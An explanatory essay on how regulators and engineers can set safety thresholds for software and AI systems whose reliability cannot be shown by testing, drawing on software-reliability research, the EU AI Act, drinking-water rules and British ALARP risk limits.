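# Setting safety thresholds for systems whose reliability cannot be certified

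## What can be required and what can be shown

A safety threshold is a stated limit on how often or how badly a system may fail, or on what it may be able to do, with a consequence for crossing it, such as a regulator refusing a licence, an operator shutting down a plant or a developer holding back a release. In aviation, rail and nuclear power these limits are often numerical, and some are extreme. The best known, for civil aircraft, is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, usually written 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give two more. One of the key computers in a planned American air traffic control system could be out of service for no more than three seconds a year, and a processor for urban trains had to have a probability of failure below 10⁻¹² per hour.

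Littlewood and Strigini, who both worked on software reliability, cared more about whether anyone could know that engineers had built such a system than about whether engineers could build one. They concluded that for complex software nobody can know this, at least until the system has spent a very long time in service. Their argument bears directly on AI systems, for many of which nobody has confirmed even modest reliability. It needs little mathematics but depends on a few distinctions.

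### Counting failures

A system fails when it does the wrong thing in use, whether or not its behaviour complied with a written specification. The way engineers measure how often it fails depends on its job. For a system that controls something continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, they use a failure rate, such as the number of failures per hour. A reactor's emergency shutdown system sits idle almost all the time, so they use its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it has to act. Other measures are availability, the share of time that a system is operational, and the probability of completing a mission without failure.

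Choosing among these measures of reliability takes judgment. Flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a limit on failures per flight may be more suitable than a limit per hour. Littlewood and Strigini suspect that in air traffic control, many short outages are more dangerous than a few long ones with the same total downtime.

Software can have a failure probability even though it does not wear out and a program that fails on one input will normally fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, attributes the element of chance to the program's use, because nobody knows when an input that triggers a given fault will next turn up. The same reasoning covers neural networks. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses a network that detects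 objects for an emergency braking system. Although the network is deterministic and keeps no memory of earlier images, the paper models its probability of failure as the long-run share of wrong responses to random images.

A system's failure rate depends on how and where it is used. Its operational profile is the mix of situations it meets in real use, and a test gives a valid estimate of the failure rate only if its cases come from that mix in the right proportions. Littlewood points out that the reliability of the same operating system can differ greatly from one site to another, and that no method existed for testing a program in one environment and predicting its reliability in another.

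Even when the measure and the profile are settled, a system's "reliability" can mean any of three numbers. The achieved level is the rate at which the system actually fails, which may never be known. The required level is the highest failure rate that a hazard analysis allows. The demonstrated level is the rate that the evidence shows, at a stated confidence, the system does not exceed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, make the same distinction for AI by separating the question of how good a system has to be from that of how far to trust it.

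A system that fails once per 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of getting through a 1,000-hour test without a failure, so passing that test proves little. Its chance of getting through 3,000 hours is only 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 hours can therefore rule out a failure rate worse than one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the tester has no evidence that it is.

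### One in a billion of what?

A limit is meaningless without its unit, which matters especially for AI because software can act so fast. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, considers a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically once per billion decisions. A billion decisions take a million seconds, so the system fails about every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year.

Aviation's limit is one failure per billion *hours*. Yao's system makes 3.6 million decisions an hour, so at one failure per billion decisions, its hourly failure rate is 3.6 million times the aviation limit. To meet that limit, it could fail at most about 2.8 times in 10¹⁶ decisions.

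Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the general conversion. If a program handles K inputs an hour and fails on each with a constant probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

and for small probabilities p is close to P/(Kt). They work through a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second and may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. It has to keep its failure probability per input below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

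The conversion treats every wrong output as a system failure, which is often too strict. The study of emergency braking computes the chance of a malfunction from the detector's misses over a set of images, because one missed image may not matter. Anyone setting a per-decision threshold has to state how many decisions the system makes in an hour and how many wrong ones in a row it takes to hurt someone.

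### What a clean test record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini start with the best result a tester could get, in which the software has run for t₀ hours under perfectly realistic conditions without failing. They then ask how much longer it will run without a failure.

They assume that failures arrive at some constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of lasting another t hours is e^(−λt). Next they need a description of what the observer believed about λ before the test. For an observer with no prior knowledge they treat every value of λ as equally likely. The test then shifts that belief by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence: high failure rates would probably have produced a failure in t₀ hours, so they lose weight, and the belief about λ takes the form t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over this belief gives

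R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where R(t) is the probability of surviving another t hours.

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. It has about one chance in a million of running another billion. A median time to failure of a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

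Treating all failure rates as equally likely means taking a thousand failures an hour as seriously as one a year, and the two authors admit that this starting point is "rather unrealistic". So they repeat the calculation for an observer with real beliefs, perhaps based on trust in the development method. The requirement this time is a median life of a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the observer must have had nearly all of the necessary confidence before the test. In one solution, the observer gave the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test, and the test raised that to 50%. In another, the figure before the test was 49.9%.

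I think this second calculation is more important because it does not depend on any particular way of modelling ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini add that classical statistics, which does not use prior beliefs, generally gives results within a factor of ten of theirs unless the prior beliefs are extremely strong, whereas the gap they are worried about is a factor of many thousands.

### Why more debugging does not close the gap

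Real software fails in testing, and programmers fix the faults they find. The resulting trend in failures is further evidence about reliability. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the lengthening intervals between failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied one such model to test data from a command and control system.

| Failures so far | Total execution time on test (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) |
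|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 |

The 1993 paper gives these figures without a unit, but Littlewood's 2000 paper reprints them with execution time in seconds. The data therefore cover about 21 hours of execution and end with a mean time to failure of under 18 minutes. The trend matters more than the absolute figures. Between the 40th and 130th failures, testing time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

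This was one program and one model, but Littlewood reports the same pattern in every data set that his research centre had analysed. The pattern arises because some faults appear far more often than others. Testers tend to find the frequent ones first, and removing those improves reliability a lot. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes most growth data as a short period of frequent failures followed by a long period of failures at a constant low rate, which is even less encouraging than a slow decline.

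A fix can introduce a new fault, and nothing in the program's earlier history limits how bad that fault might be. Littlewood's conservative advice is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the last fix.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, came to the same conclusion by calculating how long a tester would have to wait for a single failure. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, 114,155 years with ten copies, and 114 years with ten thousand. Stopping at the first failure leaves a large chance of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one, so an adequate test would take even longer.

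They also used reliability growth models to extrapolate the improvement seen in six experimental programs until the predicted failure rate met the requirement. They then calculated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be removed. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend would hold throughout.

Butler and Finelli describe one exception, which readers tend to overlook. A system needs far less testing time if it receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If it gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. They set the case aside because such systems are not real-time control systems, and because systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one. They also warn that checking an output often takes longer than producing it. The exception may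 still matter for software that makes a few consequential decisions a day, if someone can generate realistic cases and judge the answers.

### Development records, proofs and small steps

Since so much of the confidence has to come from outside the test, the question is what could justify it.

A development method's good track record is only limited evidence that its next system will meet an extreme requirement. If the method has produced n systems and all of them met the requirement, an observer who started with no view about the method should put the probability that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next system falls short. Even 11/12 is probably too high, because it assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and no one has a measure of how similar, for example, an automatic landing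 system is to a fly-by-wire control system. It also assumes that the earlier systems are known to have succeeded, which takes years of service to find out.

In aviation, following the recommended development practices does not show that software meets the failure rate expected of it. Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) examines DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software, which set 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 where it would be "hazardous" and 66 where it would be catastrophic. Rushby takes the corresponding failure rates to be about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. He asks why eight more objectives should make software a hundred times less likely to fail, and why a stricter rule on test coverage should then reduce the rate by another factor of a hundred. There is no good answer, since the objectives may well make software better but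 nobody derived the failure rates from them.

A mathematical proof covers all inputs at once, but it has two weaknesses. The proof may contain a mistake, in which case the true failure rate could be anywhere from very low to very high. It also relies on a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Better tools can reduce the first risk but help less with the second. Rushby regards misunderstood requirements as the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said there were no such problems at the time.

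Rushby develops an idea of Littlewood's that gives proof a stronger role in the argument. Software is perfect, in this sense, if it will never fail, however long it runs. Nobody will grant that a given program is certainly perfect, but an assessor might think it 99% likely to be. That assessor can then give it at least a 99% chance of surviving a billion hours, or any other length of time. The formula t₀/(t₀ + t) excludes this result because it assumes an observer who spreads belief evenly over all failure rates and so gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero. It doesn't apply to an assessor who does give zero some weight. But the only credible basis for the 99% is a close understanding of a small, simple program, and Rushby has monitors and backup systems in mind.

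Engineers also build trust by making small changes. They take a product with a good record, replace the weakest part with one that has tested better, and leave the result in service long enough to gather new evidence. This works when the parts interact in simple ways. In large software systems they often don't, and after a long history of fixes the next change is about as likely to do harm as good.

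Combining several kinds of evidence helps somewhat. The software for the reactor protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, went through one of the most thorough assessments of its time. The evidence included extensive testing, an exceptionally large static analysis (an examination of the code without running it) and information about how the software was produced. According to Littlewood, the experts' consensus was that this evidence supported a figure of 10⁻³ failures per demand, but not the 10⁻⁴ originally required. The supported figure is also far less strict than those used in aviation.

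### Why anyone asks for a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini argue that extreme reliability requirements are meaningful even though no one can check them. A rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is hardly excessive for one aircraft system. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, it gives about a 0.1 chance of at least one failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many other critical systems.

Rushby reconstructs the reasoning behind the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. US aviation rules require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten critical subsystems, with ten potentially catastrophic failures in each, then each failure can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If all hundred of his failure conditions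 occurred at that rate in a larger fleet of 1,000 aircraft, the fleet would suffer about ten catastrophes in 30 years.

The required level thus depends on the hazard and the size of the fleet, and it remains necessary even if tests can't demonstrate it. A system may still meet that level without a demonstration, and some systems turn out to be extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, and Littlewood notes that the service records of recent civil aircraft bore out engineers' earlier claims. Equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket. No measurement could have distinguished the two cases before the systems entered service. The remaining options, both named by Littlewood and Strigini, are to decide on other grounds that a system is good enough or to arrange its surroundings so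 that less depends on it.

### What learned systems add

Everything so far applies to ordinary software, which people write to a specification. Several of these steps are harder for a system that learns its behaviour from data.

One difficulty is saying what counts as a failure. *SoK* (2026), a study of what goes wrong in evaluations under the Common Criteria (a framework for evaluating the security of products), observes that evaluators work through lists of specific protocols, versions and key sizes. A learned component has no such list. Its characteristic failures, such as errors on inputs crafted to fool it or drift away from the data it learned from, have to be discovered. The study finds it unclear what a requirement for a classifier should even assert. That undermines proof, which needs a statement to prove. It also weakens testing, because attackers search for bad inputs instead of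 drawing them from the operational profile, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use predicts little.

Learned systems are also hard to inspect. In the assurance tradition, the main remedy for the limits of testing is to understand critical components almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, report that this level of understanding is considered infeasible for AI and machine learning. Their 2025 revision repeats that testing alone is insufficient for very high confidence. If they are right, an assessor has little basis for the strong prior belief that the 1993 calculation requires, and nobody could claim that a large network is "possibly perfect".

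The third difficulty is that developers often retrain and adjust AI models, and any change to a network's weights creates a new version. Under Littlewood's conservative rule, each version starts again with zero failure-free hours. Making changes in small steps is of limited help, because its value depends on knowing how a change in one part affects the rest.

Work on learned systems since 2024 has mostly built on these limits rather than loosened them. The 2025 braking study treats a network's errors as equivalent to random failures, so the old arithmetic carries over unchanged. Zhao, Salako and colleagues, who revisited the problem using automated vehicles as their example, called it an open question how to combine test results with other evidence in a statistically principled way. More ambitiously, *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains* (Michelucci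 and Venturini, 2025) applies extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. This could be useful where errors vary in size, as when a model predicts a dose or a distance, and where large errors behave like bigger versions of small ones. Software failures often don't fit this pattern because they tend to come from odd combinations of circumstances. Butler and Finelli's objection to all such models also still applies, because data from the observable range cannot confirm that the curve holds outside it.

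The supply of test hours has changed more than the theory. In 1993, Butler and Finelli assumed that a tester could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive flight computer. A million copies of an AI model can run at once and accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks, which may make it possible to demonstrate demanding reliability levels for some narrow tasks. However, these hours are useful evidence only if the copies meet a fair sample of real situations, someone can recognise a failure among the outputs, and the model stays the same throughout. At 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a million copies in continuous public service would also produce about one such failure every six weeks.

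## Choosing what replaces a standard that cannot be shown to be met

When a hazard analysis requires a failure rate that no feasible test can confirm, whoever sets the threshold has five choices. They can keep the absolute standard, forbid the system's use, require good practice instead of a number, enforce a weaker standard that can be checked, or keep the absolute standard only as a goal and enforce a separate limit. Regulators have tried all five, sometimes several in one law.

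### The five choices in use

European law on medical devices keeps an absolute standard. Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible", and from 2012 the European edition of the relevant engineering standard barred them from considering cost. The rule contains no number, but compliance is as hard to confirm as a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because a manufacturer can nearly always add another safeguard.

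The EU AI Act forbids some uses outright, such as social scoring. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the ban applies from 2 December 2026.

A ban needs no threshold for an app built to undress people in photographs, but it still needs one for general image generators. The ban covers them only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, so someone still has to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

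Airborne software is the best-known case of requiring good practice instead of a number. In 1985 the committee behind DO-178A, an earlier version of the DO-178B guidelines, considered setting numerical limits on software errors but decided against it because, as Littlewood and Strigini report, no available method of estimating such errors was trustworthy enough for certification. The document therefore gives guidance on development and documentation but sets no failure rate. Aviation kept its limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour but excluded software faults from it.

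Littlewood and Strigini object that this approach requires a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, accepts a method that provides far less assurance than necessary. They add that certifiers had long treated hardware the same way, with reliability figures that counted failures from parts breaking or wearing out but not from design mistakes. That was sometimes reasonable while designs were simple and changed little between generations, but complex software meets neither condition.

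Littlewood and Strigini point to British nuclear guidance as an example of an enforceable level that someone can check. Under that guidance, designers could never assume a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software and had to get any further protection from separate equipment.

American drinking water law combines an unenforceable health goal with an enforceable limit. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the goal for each contaminant at the level where it expects no harm, with a margin of safety. For many substances that cause cancer, the goal is zero. The EPA generally has to set the limit as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. For arsenic, the goal is zero and the limit is 10 micrograms per litre.

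The EPA's 2024 rule on PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, is the closest parallel to the problem of unprovable reliability. The goal for each was again zero, but the agency set the limit at four parts per trillion because that was the lowest concentration laboratories could reliably measure. This limit reflects what can be measured, and stating the goal of zero alongside it makes clear that it isn't a safe dose. Where measurement isn't feasible, the Act lets the EPA require a treatment technique instead, as it does for the parasite *Cryptosporidium*. The EPA also has to review its standards at least every six years, so a limit can move towards the goal as measurement and treatment improve.

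### How the EU AI Act dealt with residual risk

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help run critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems have to manage their risks. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have required them to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, until the residual risk, which remains after all safeguards, was "judged acceptable".

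Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argue that the proposed requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" was unworkable. The wording closely followed the medical devices regulation but left out its definition of that phrase, under which manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The omission suggested a strict reading, which the Commission had already insisted on for medical devices. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, had allowed manufacturers to weigh cost against safety, with a heavy bias towards safety. The Commission objected in 2010, and the 2012 European edition required manufacturers to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

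The organisations that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer should stop reducing risk and put the product on sale. One trade publication advised companies that wanted to consider the economic impact of risk to do so in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe this as advice to conceal cost-benefit analyses. But the advice also fits an ordinary wish to keep business risks separate from risks to patients, and the paper does not report how many firms followed it or compare device safety before and after the change. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that manufacturers, who all have to stop reducing risk at some point, are unlikely to record their real reason for stopping in the safety file if the rule forbids it.

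Something else then has to determine when risk reduction can stop. In device certification it is the "state of the art". A manufacturer can cite its use of state-of-the-art measures as evidence that it has reduced risks as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider the term so vague that it is circular, since it is unclear whether standards should follow the state of the art or define it. They expect AI developers to look to the large technology companies for good practice, and those companies may change their practice for commercial reasons. Their example is Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. A rule that looked absolute could therefore loosen because competition had increased, without any legislator deciding that it should.

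The other two EU institutions proposed changes. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to limit risk management to the risks "most likely to occur". This would have been a serious gap for catastrophic failures, because the worst ones are usually unlikely. The European Parliament preferred "reasonably foreseeable" risks. Under its June 2023 amendments, providers would reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" until the remaining risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and would involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant.

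Courts have long assessed reasonableness in negligence cases. Common law judges consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions cost, and how much the precautions would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Fraser and Bello y Villarino illustrate the last factor with speed limits. A limit of five kilometres an hour would make roads safer but remove most of the point of driving. They also cite guidance on electrosurgical units, which cut tissue with electric current. Lowering the power reduces the risk, but below a certain level the device stops working properly and the patient is worse off.

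Weighing risk against benefit can also be stricter than demanding maximum effort. A developer may do everything possible and still end up with a system too dangerous for the good it does. A rule based only on the developer's effort would allow this system.

The main difficulty is that the company itself makes these judgments, before anyone has used the system, and it saves money by deciding that further precautions are too expensive. Some of the judgments concern rights such as freedom from discrimination, which even courts struggle with. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that this is a strong objection, but answer that the law should give safety more weight than cost and resolve uncertainty in favour of caution. They also want regulators and affected groups to help decide what is acceptable, because industry insiders dominate the standards bodies and have little experience with human rights.

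The final law draws on each draft. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as amended to July 2026. Providers must reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development", and the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The law keeps Parliament's "technically feasible" but drops its "reasonably" before "judged" and the reference to outside stakeholders. The Article doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable or who makes the judgment. It requires testing before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but gives no figures, so providers will have to choose them wherever technical standards don't.

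Another paragraph limits the Article to risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this would exclude hazards that nobody knows how to reduce, which are the ones where a threshold matters most. Courts may not read it that way, but the wording is loose enough that someone could argue for it.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the final text lets providers weigh costs at all. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), thinks it does, reading it in line with the safety principle ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a provider may stop reducing a risk when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. On this view, the Act bans the uses whose risks no precaution could make tolerable. He also infers that the acceptable level of risk must fall as technology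 improves, so a bias nobody can remove today may become unacceptable once someone finds a way. This is a sensible interpretation, but the phrase "reasonably practicable" does not appear in Article 9, and a provider who relies on it risks a court disagreeing.

No provider has yet had to defend such a judgment under Article 9. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The European Union attributes the change partly to delays in preparing the technical standards meant to help providers comply. A rule without a stated level is prone to this problem because providers and regulators have little to measure a system against until someone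 writes down what counts as good practice.

### Should the strict standard go?

The practical reason to replace an uncheckable standard is that officials cannot use it to decide approvals. An official who applied it honestly would have to reject every complex system. To approve one, an official has to rely on other grounds, which the strict rule gives them no reason to record. DO-178A was more transparent in this respect than the rule for medical devices, because the committee stated that it had dropped the number and explained why.

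Littlewood and Strigini mention a second argument, that requirements too strict to use in approving a product do more to support lawsuits than to protect users. After an accident, a claimant could point to a limit that the manufacturer had accepted but never shown it could meet, but before the accident that limit would not have kept any unsafe product off the market.

They reply that such a number usually comes from a risk analysis of the aircraft or plant around the computer. If nobody can show that the computer meets its requirement, nobody can show that the plant meets one of its own requirements, and deleting the figure from the software specification doesn't change that. At the very least, they want analysts to repeat the risk analysis with pessimistic figures for the computer and see how much worse the result becomes.

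At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier had about a 0.1 chance of a catastrophic failure in 30 years, which implies roughly 10⁸ hours of flight. Ten flight computers could complete 30,000 hours of testing in about four months. If none failed, this would rule out a rate worse than 10⁻⁴ per hour with 95% confidence. If a regulator made 10⁻⁴ the new standard, that evidence would satisfy it but would also be compatible with 10,000 catastrophic failures in the fleet over the same 30 years. The true number could be far lower, but the new standard would not require it to be.

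Some people conclude that a system nobody can show to be safe should not be built. Littlewood and Strigini take this option seriously and distinguish two situations. In the first, a plant already operates within its accepted risk and a computer would only replace a working part. They advise scepticism if the computer would need to be extremely reliable. In the second, the computer adds something new, such as the protection against some pilot errors that fly-by-wire controls provide. Refusing the computer then means giving up that protection, so the decision has to weigh both the benefit and the modest reliability that anyone can demonstrate.

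Sometimes the required reliability is not extreme. Human surgeons make enough errors that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the overall risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that the AI systems with the greatest potential value, such as those for medical triage, may also pose the highest risks because they work where the stakes are high. Leaving a system unbuilt is therefore easiest to justify when it would bring little benefit or when something safer already does the same job.

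Another option is to require only that the new system not make things worse, but this can be hard to apply. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an alarm that warns an operator of danger. A new model might miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and its effect on safety would also depend on its display and the operators' training. The comparison is easy only if the new alarm behaves almost exactly like the old one.

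Both sides are right, but about different uses of the threshold. An official deciding whether to approve a system needs a limit that can be checked against evidence. A risk analyst needs the level of safety appropriate to the hazard, even if no one can demonstrate that a system meets it. Problems arise when the same figure is used for both purposes.

### Asking for a guarantee

Some AI researchers think strict standards could become provable. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world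 model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

If this worked, a regulator could again decide whether a system met a limit such as 10⁻⁹. The certificate would cover situations that no tester had thought of or had time to sample. The paper also argues that the main alternatives are inadequate for powerful AI. The arithmetic of failure-free testing supports that view, but only for testing.

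However, a certificate is only as good as the world model behind it. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way of handling this kind of dependence. If a safety argument rests on an assumption A, the assessor estimates the probability P(A) that the assumption is true and treats the system as failing whenever it is false. This gives

P(failure) ≤ P(failure | A) + (1 − P(A))

Suppose a certificate states that the chance of catastrophe is at most 10⁻⁹ per mission, and assessors are 99.9% confident that the world model is adequate for that mission. The overall bound is then about 10⁻³, a million times weaker than the certificate's. This bound is pessimistic, since a flawed model won't always lead to a disaster. But almost all of it comes from doubt about the model, so a better proof would barely lower it.

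Critics of the proposal have focused on this weakness. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that the most worrying threats from AI involve physical and biological processes too complex to model precisely enough. He adds that a guarantee about a real machine would require continually inspecting it to confirm that it still matched its description.

The safety specification is also a weak point because, as noted earlier, it is hard to define what to require of a learned component.

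Guarantees are most realistic when they depend on only a small part of the world. A developer might prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, or that the ordinary software around an AI model blocks a defined list of commands. A standard-setter can reasonably demand such proofs. No one can yet provide a guarantee against all serious harm for a general-purpose model that interacts with the public, so requiring one would amount to a ban, and a legislator who wants that should say so and defend it as a ban.

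### Which choice fits

The following order of questions makes the choice easier.

1. What failure rate does the hazard allow, given how widely people will use the system? If a feasible test or proof can show that the system meets this level, the standard-setter should enforce it unchanged.
2. If not, can other equipment, human checks or a smaller scale of use make a checkable level sufficient? The rule should then enforce that level together with the arrangements it depends on.
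3. If they can't, is the possible harm grave and the benefit small, or available from something safer? In that case the rule should forbid the use.
4. If the benefit is large enough to justify going ahead, the required level should stay on record as a goal. The enforceable limit should be as close to it as the evidence can reach, with a fixed date for review. Because this means accepting a risk that nobody has ruled out, a public authority should make the decision and not the provider.
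5. If nobody can measure even a weak level, the rule can require good practice, as long as it states plainly that following the practice does not establish any failure rate.

An absolute standard that nobody can check therefore remains useful as a goal, but not as a test for approval.

In every case the rule or safety file should record both the required level and the demonstrated level. Suppose a group of hospitals wants an AI system to sort a million patient referrals a year and will accept an average of one dangerous error a year, so the required level is one dangerous error per million referrals. The developer tests the system on 30,000 representative referrals and finds no dangerous errors. The demonstrated level, with 95% confidence, is then no worse than one in 10,000, which would still allow 100 dangerous errors a year.

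If the hospitals record only the required level, staff may assume that the system achieves it. If they record only the demonstrated level, one in 10,000 may sound good enough, and nobody will have a reason to reconsider when the number of referrals doubles. If they record both, managers can see that the evidence falls short by a factor of 100 and discuss how to make up the difference. They could limit the system to 10,000 referrals a year, or pay for a test on three million. They could also have clinicians check every decision, which would be enough if the clinicians catch at least 99% of the dangerous errors. To show that with 95% confidence, the hospitals would have to plant about 300 such errors among the referrals, and the clinicians would have to find them all.

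## Weighing costs and benefits to set the level

The hospitals in that example simply decided that they could accept one dangerous error a year. Britain has an unusually explicit method for justifying such a figure, which grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government-appointed panel under the economist John Fingleton, describes the method's history in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). In 1987 the head of the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear stations. The HSE did so, and in 2001 it extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

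### Three regions of risk

The method starts from one person's chance of dying from a hazard in a given year. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable even if nobody can reduce it further. Below a lower limit, it is broadly acceptable and regulators do not press for improvements. Between the two limits, the risk is tolerable only if whoever creates it has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

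These regions are regulators' policy and do not appear in the law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as equivalent to ALARP. An employer must take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This duty applies even in the lowest region.

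The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, is revising its guidance to inspectors. The consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), repeats the HSE's general limits and adds its own for radiation accidents.

| Risk per year | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, all sources of risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
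| Death of a member of the public, all sources of risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of any one person, on or off the site, from radiation accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Radiation accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The last row has stricter limits because such accidents can affect a whole region or country. ONR calls the upper limit the basic safety level and the lower one the regulatory focus level.

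An old plant that exceeds even the upper limit may keep running if its operator shows that no further reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to bring the risk down. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting the plant. ONR also warns against hiding a dangerous period in an annual average. If a job carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of death and takes one day a year, the annual figure looks tolerable, but the operator still has to justify the risk on that day.

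### What a reduction in risk is worth

An analyst has to compare money with lives to decide whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. The usual tool is the value of preventing a death, which measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death. This figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person.

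The gross disproportion factor is one way to give safety more weight than cost, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted for AI. With a factor of 3, an employer has to pay for a measure that costs up to three times the value assigned to the deaths it would prevent. The factor should rise with the risk. According to the Taskforce, ONR's policy is that it should be very high for a plant that fails to meet a basic safety level.

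This example and its figures, including the £2 million value and the factor of 3, are illustrative. A warehouse uses robots that move among its workers. The operator expects 0.002 deaths a year, or one every 500 years, and is considering a separate emergency stop system that would reduce this to 0.0005 a year for 20 years.

- Deaths averted: (0.002 − 0.0005) × 20 = 0.03
- Value of averting them: 0.03 × £2 million = £60,000
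- Most the operator has to spend: £60,000 × 3 = £180,000

If the stop system costs £100,000, the operator has to install it, even though it costs more than the £60,000 benefit. (The calculation gives a death in year 20 the same weight as one in year 1. Many analysts would discount the later one.)

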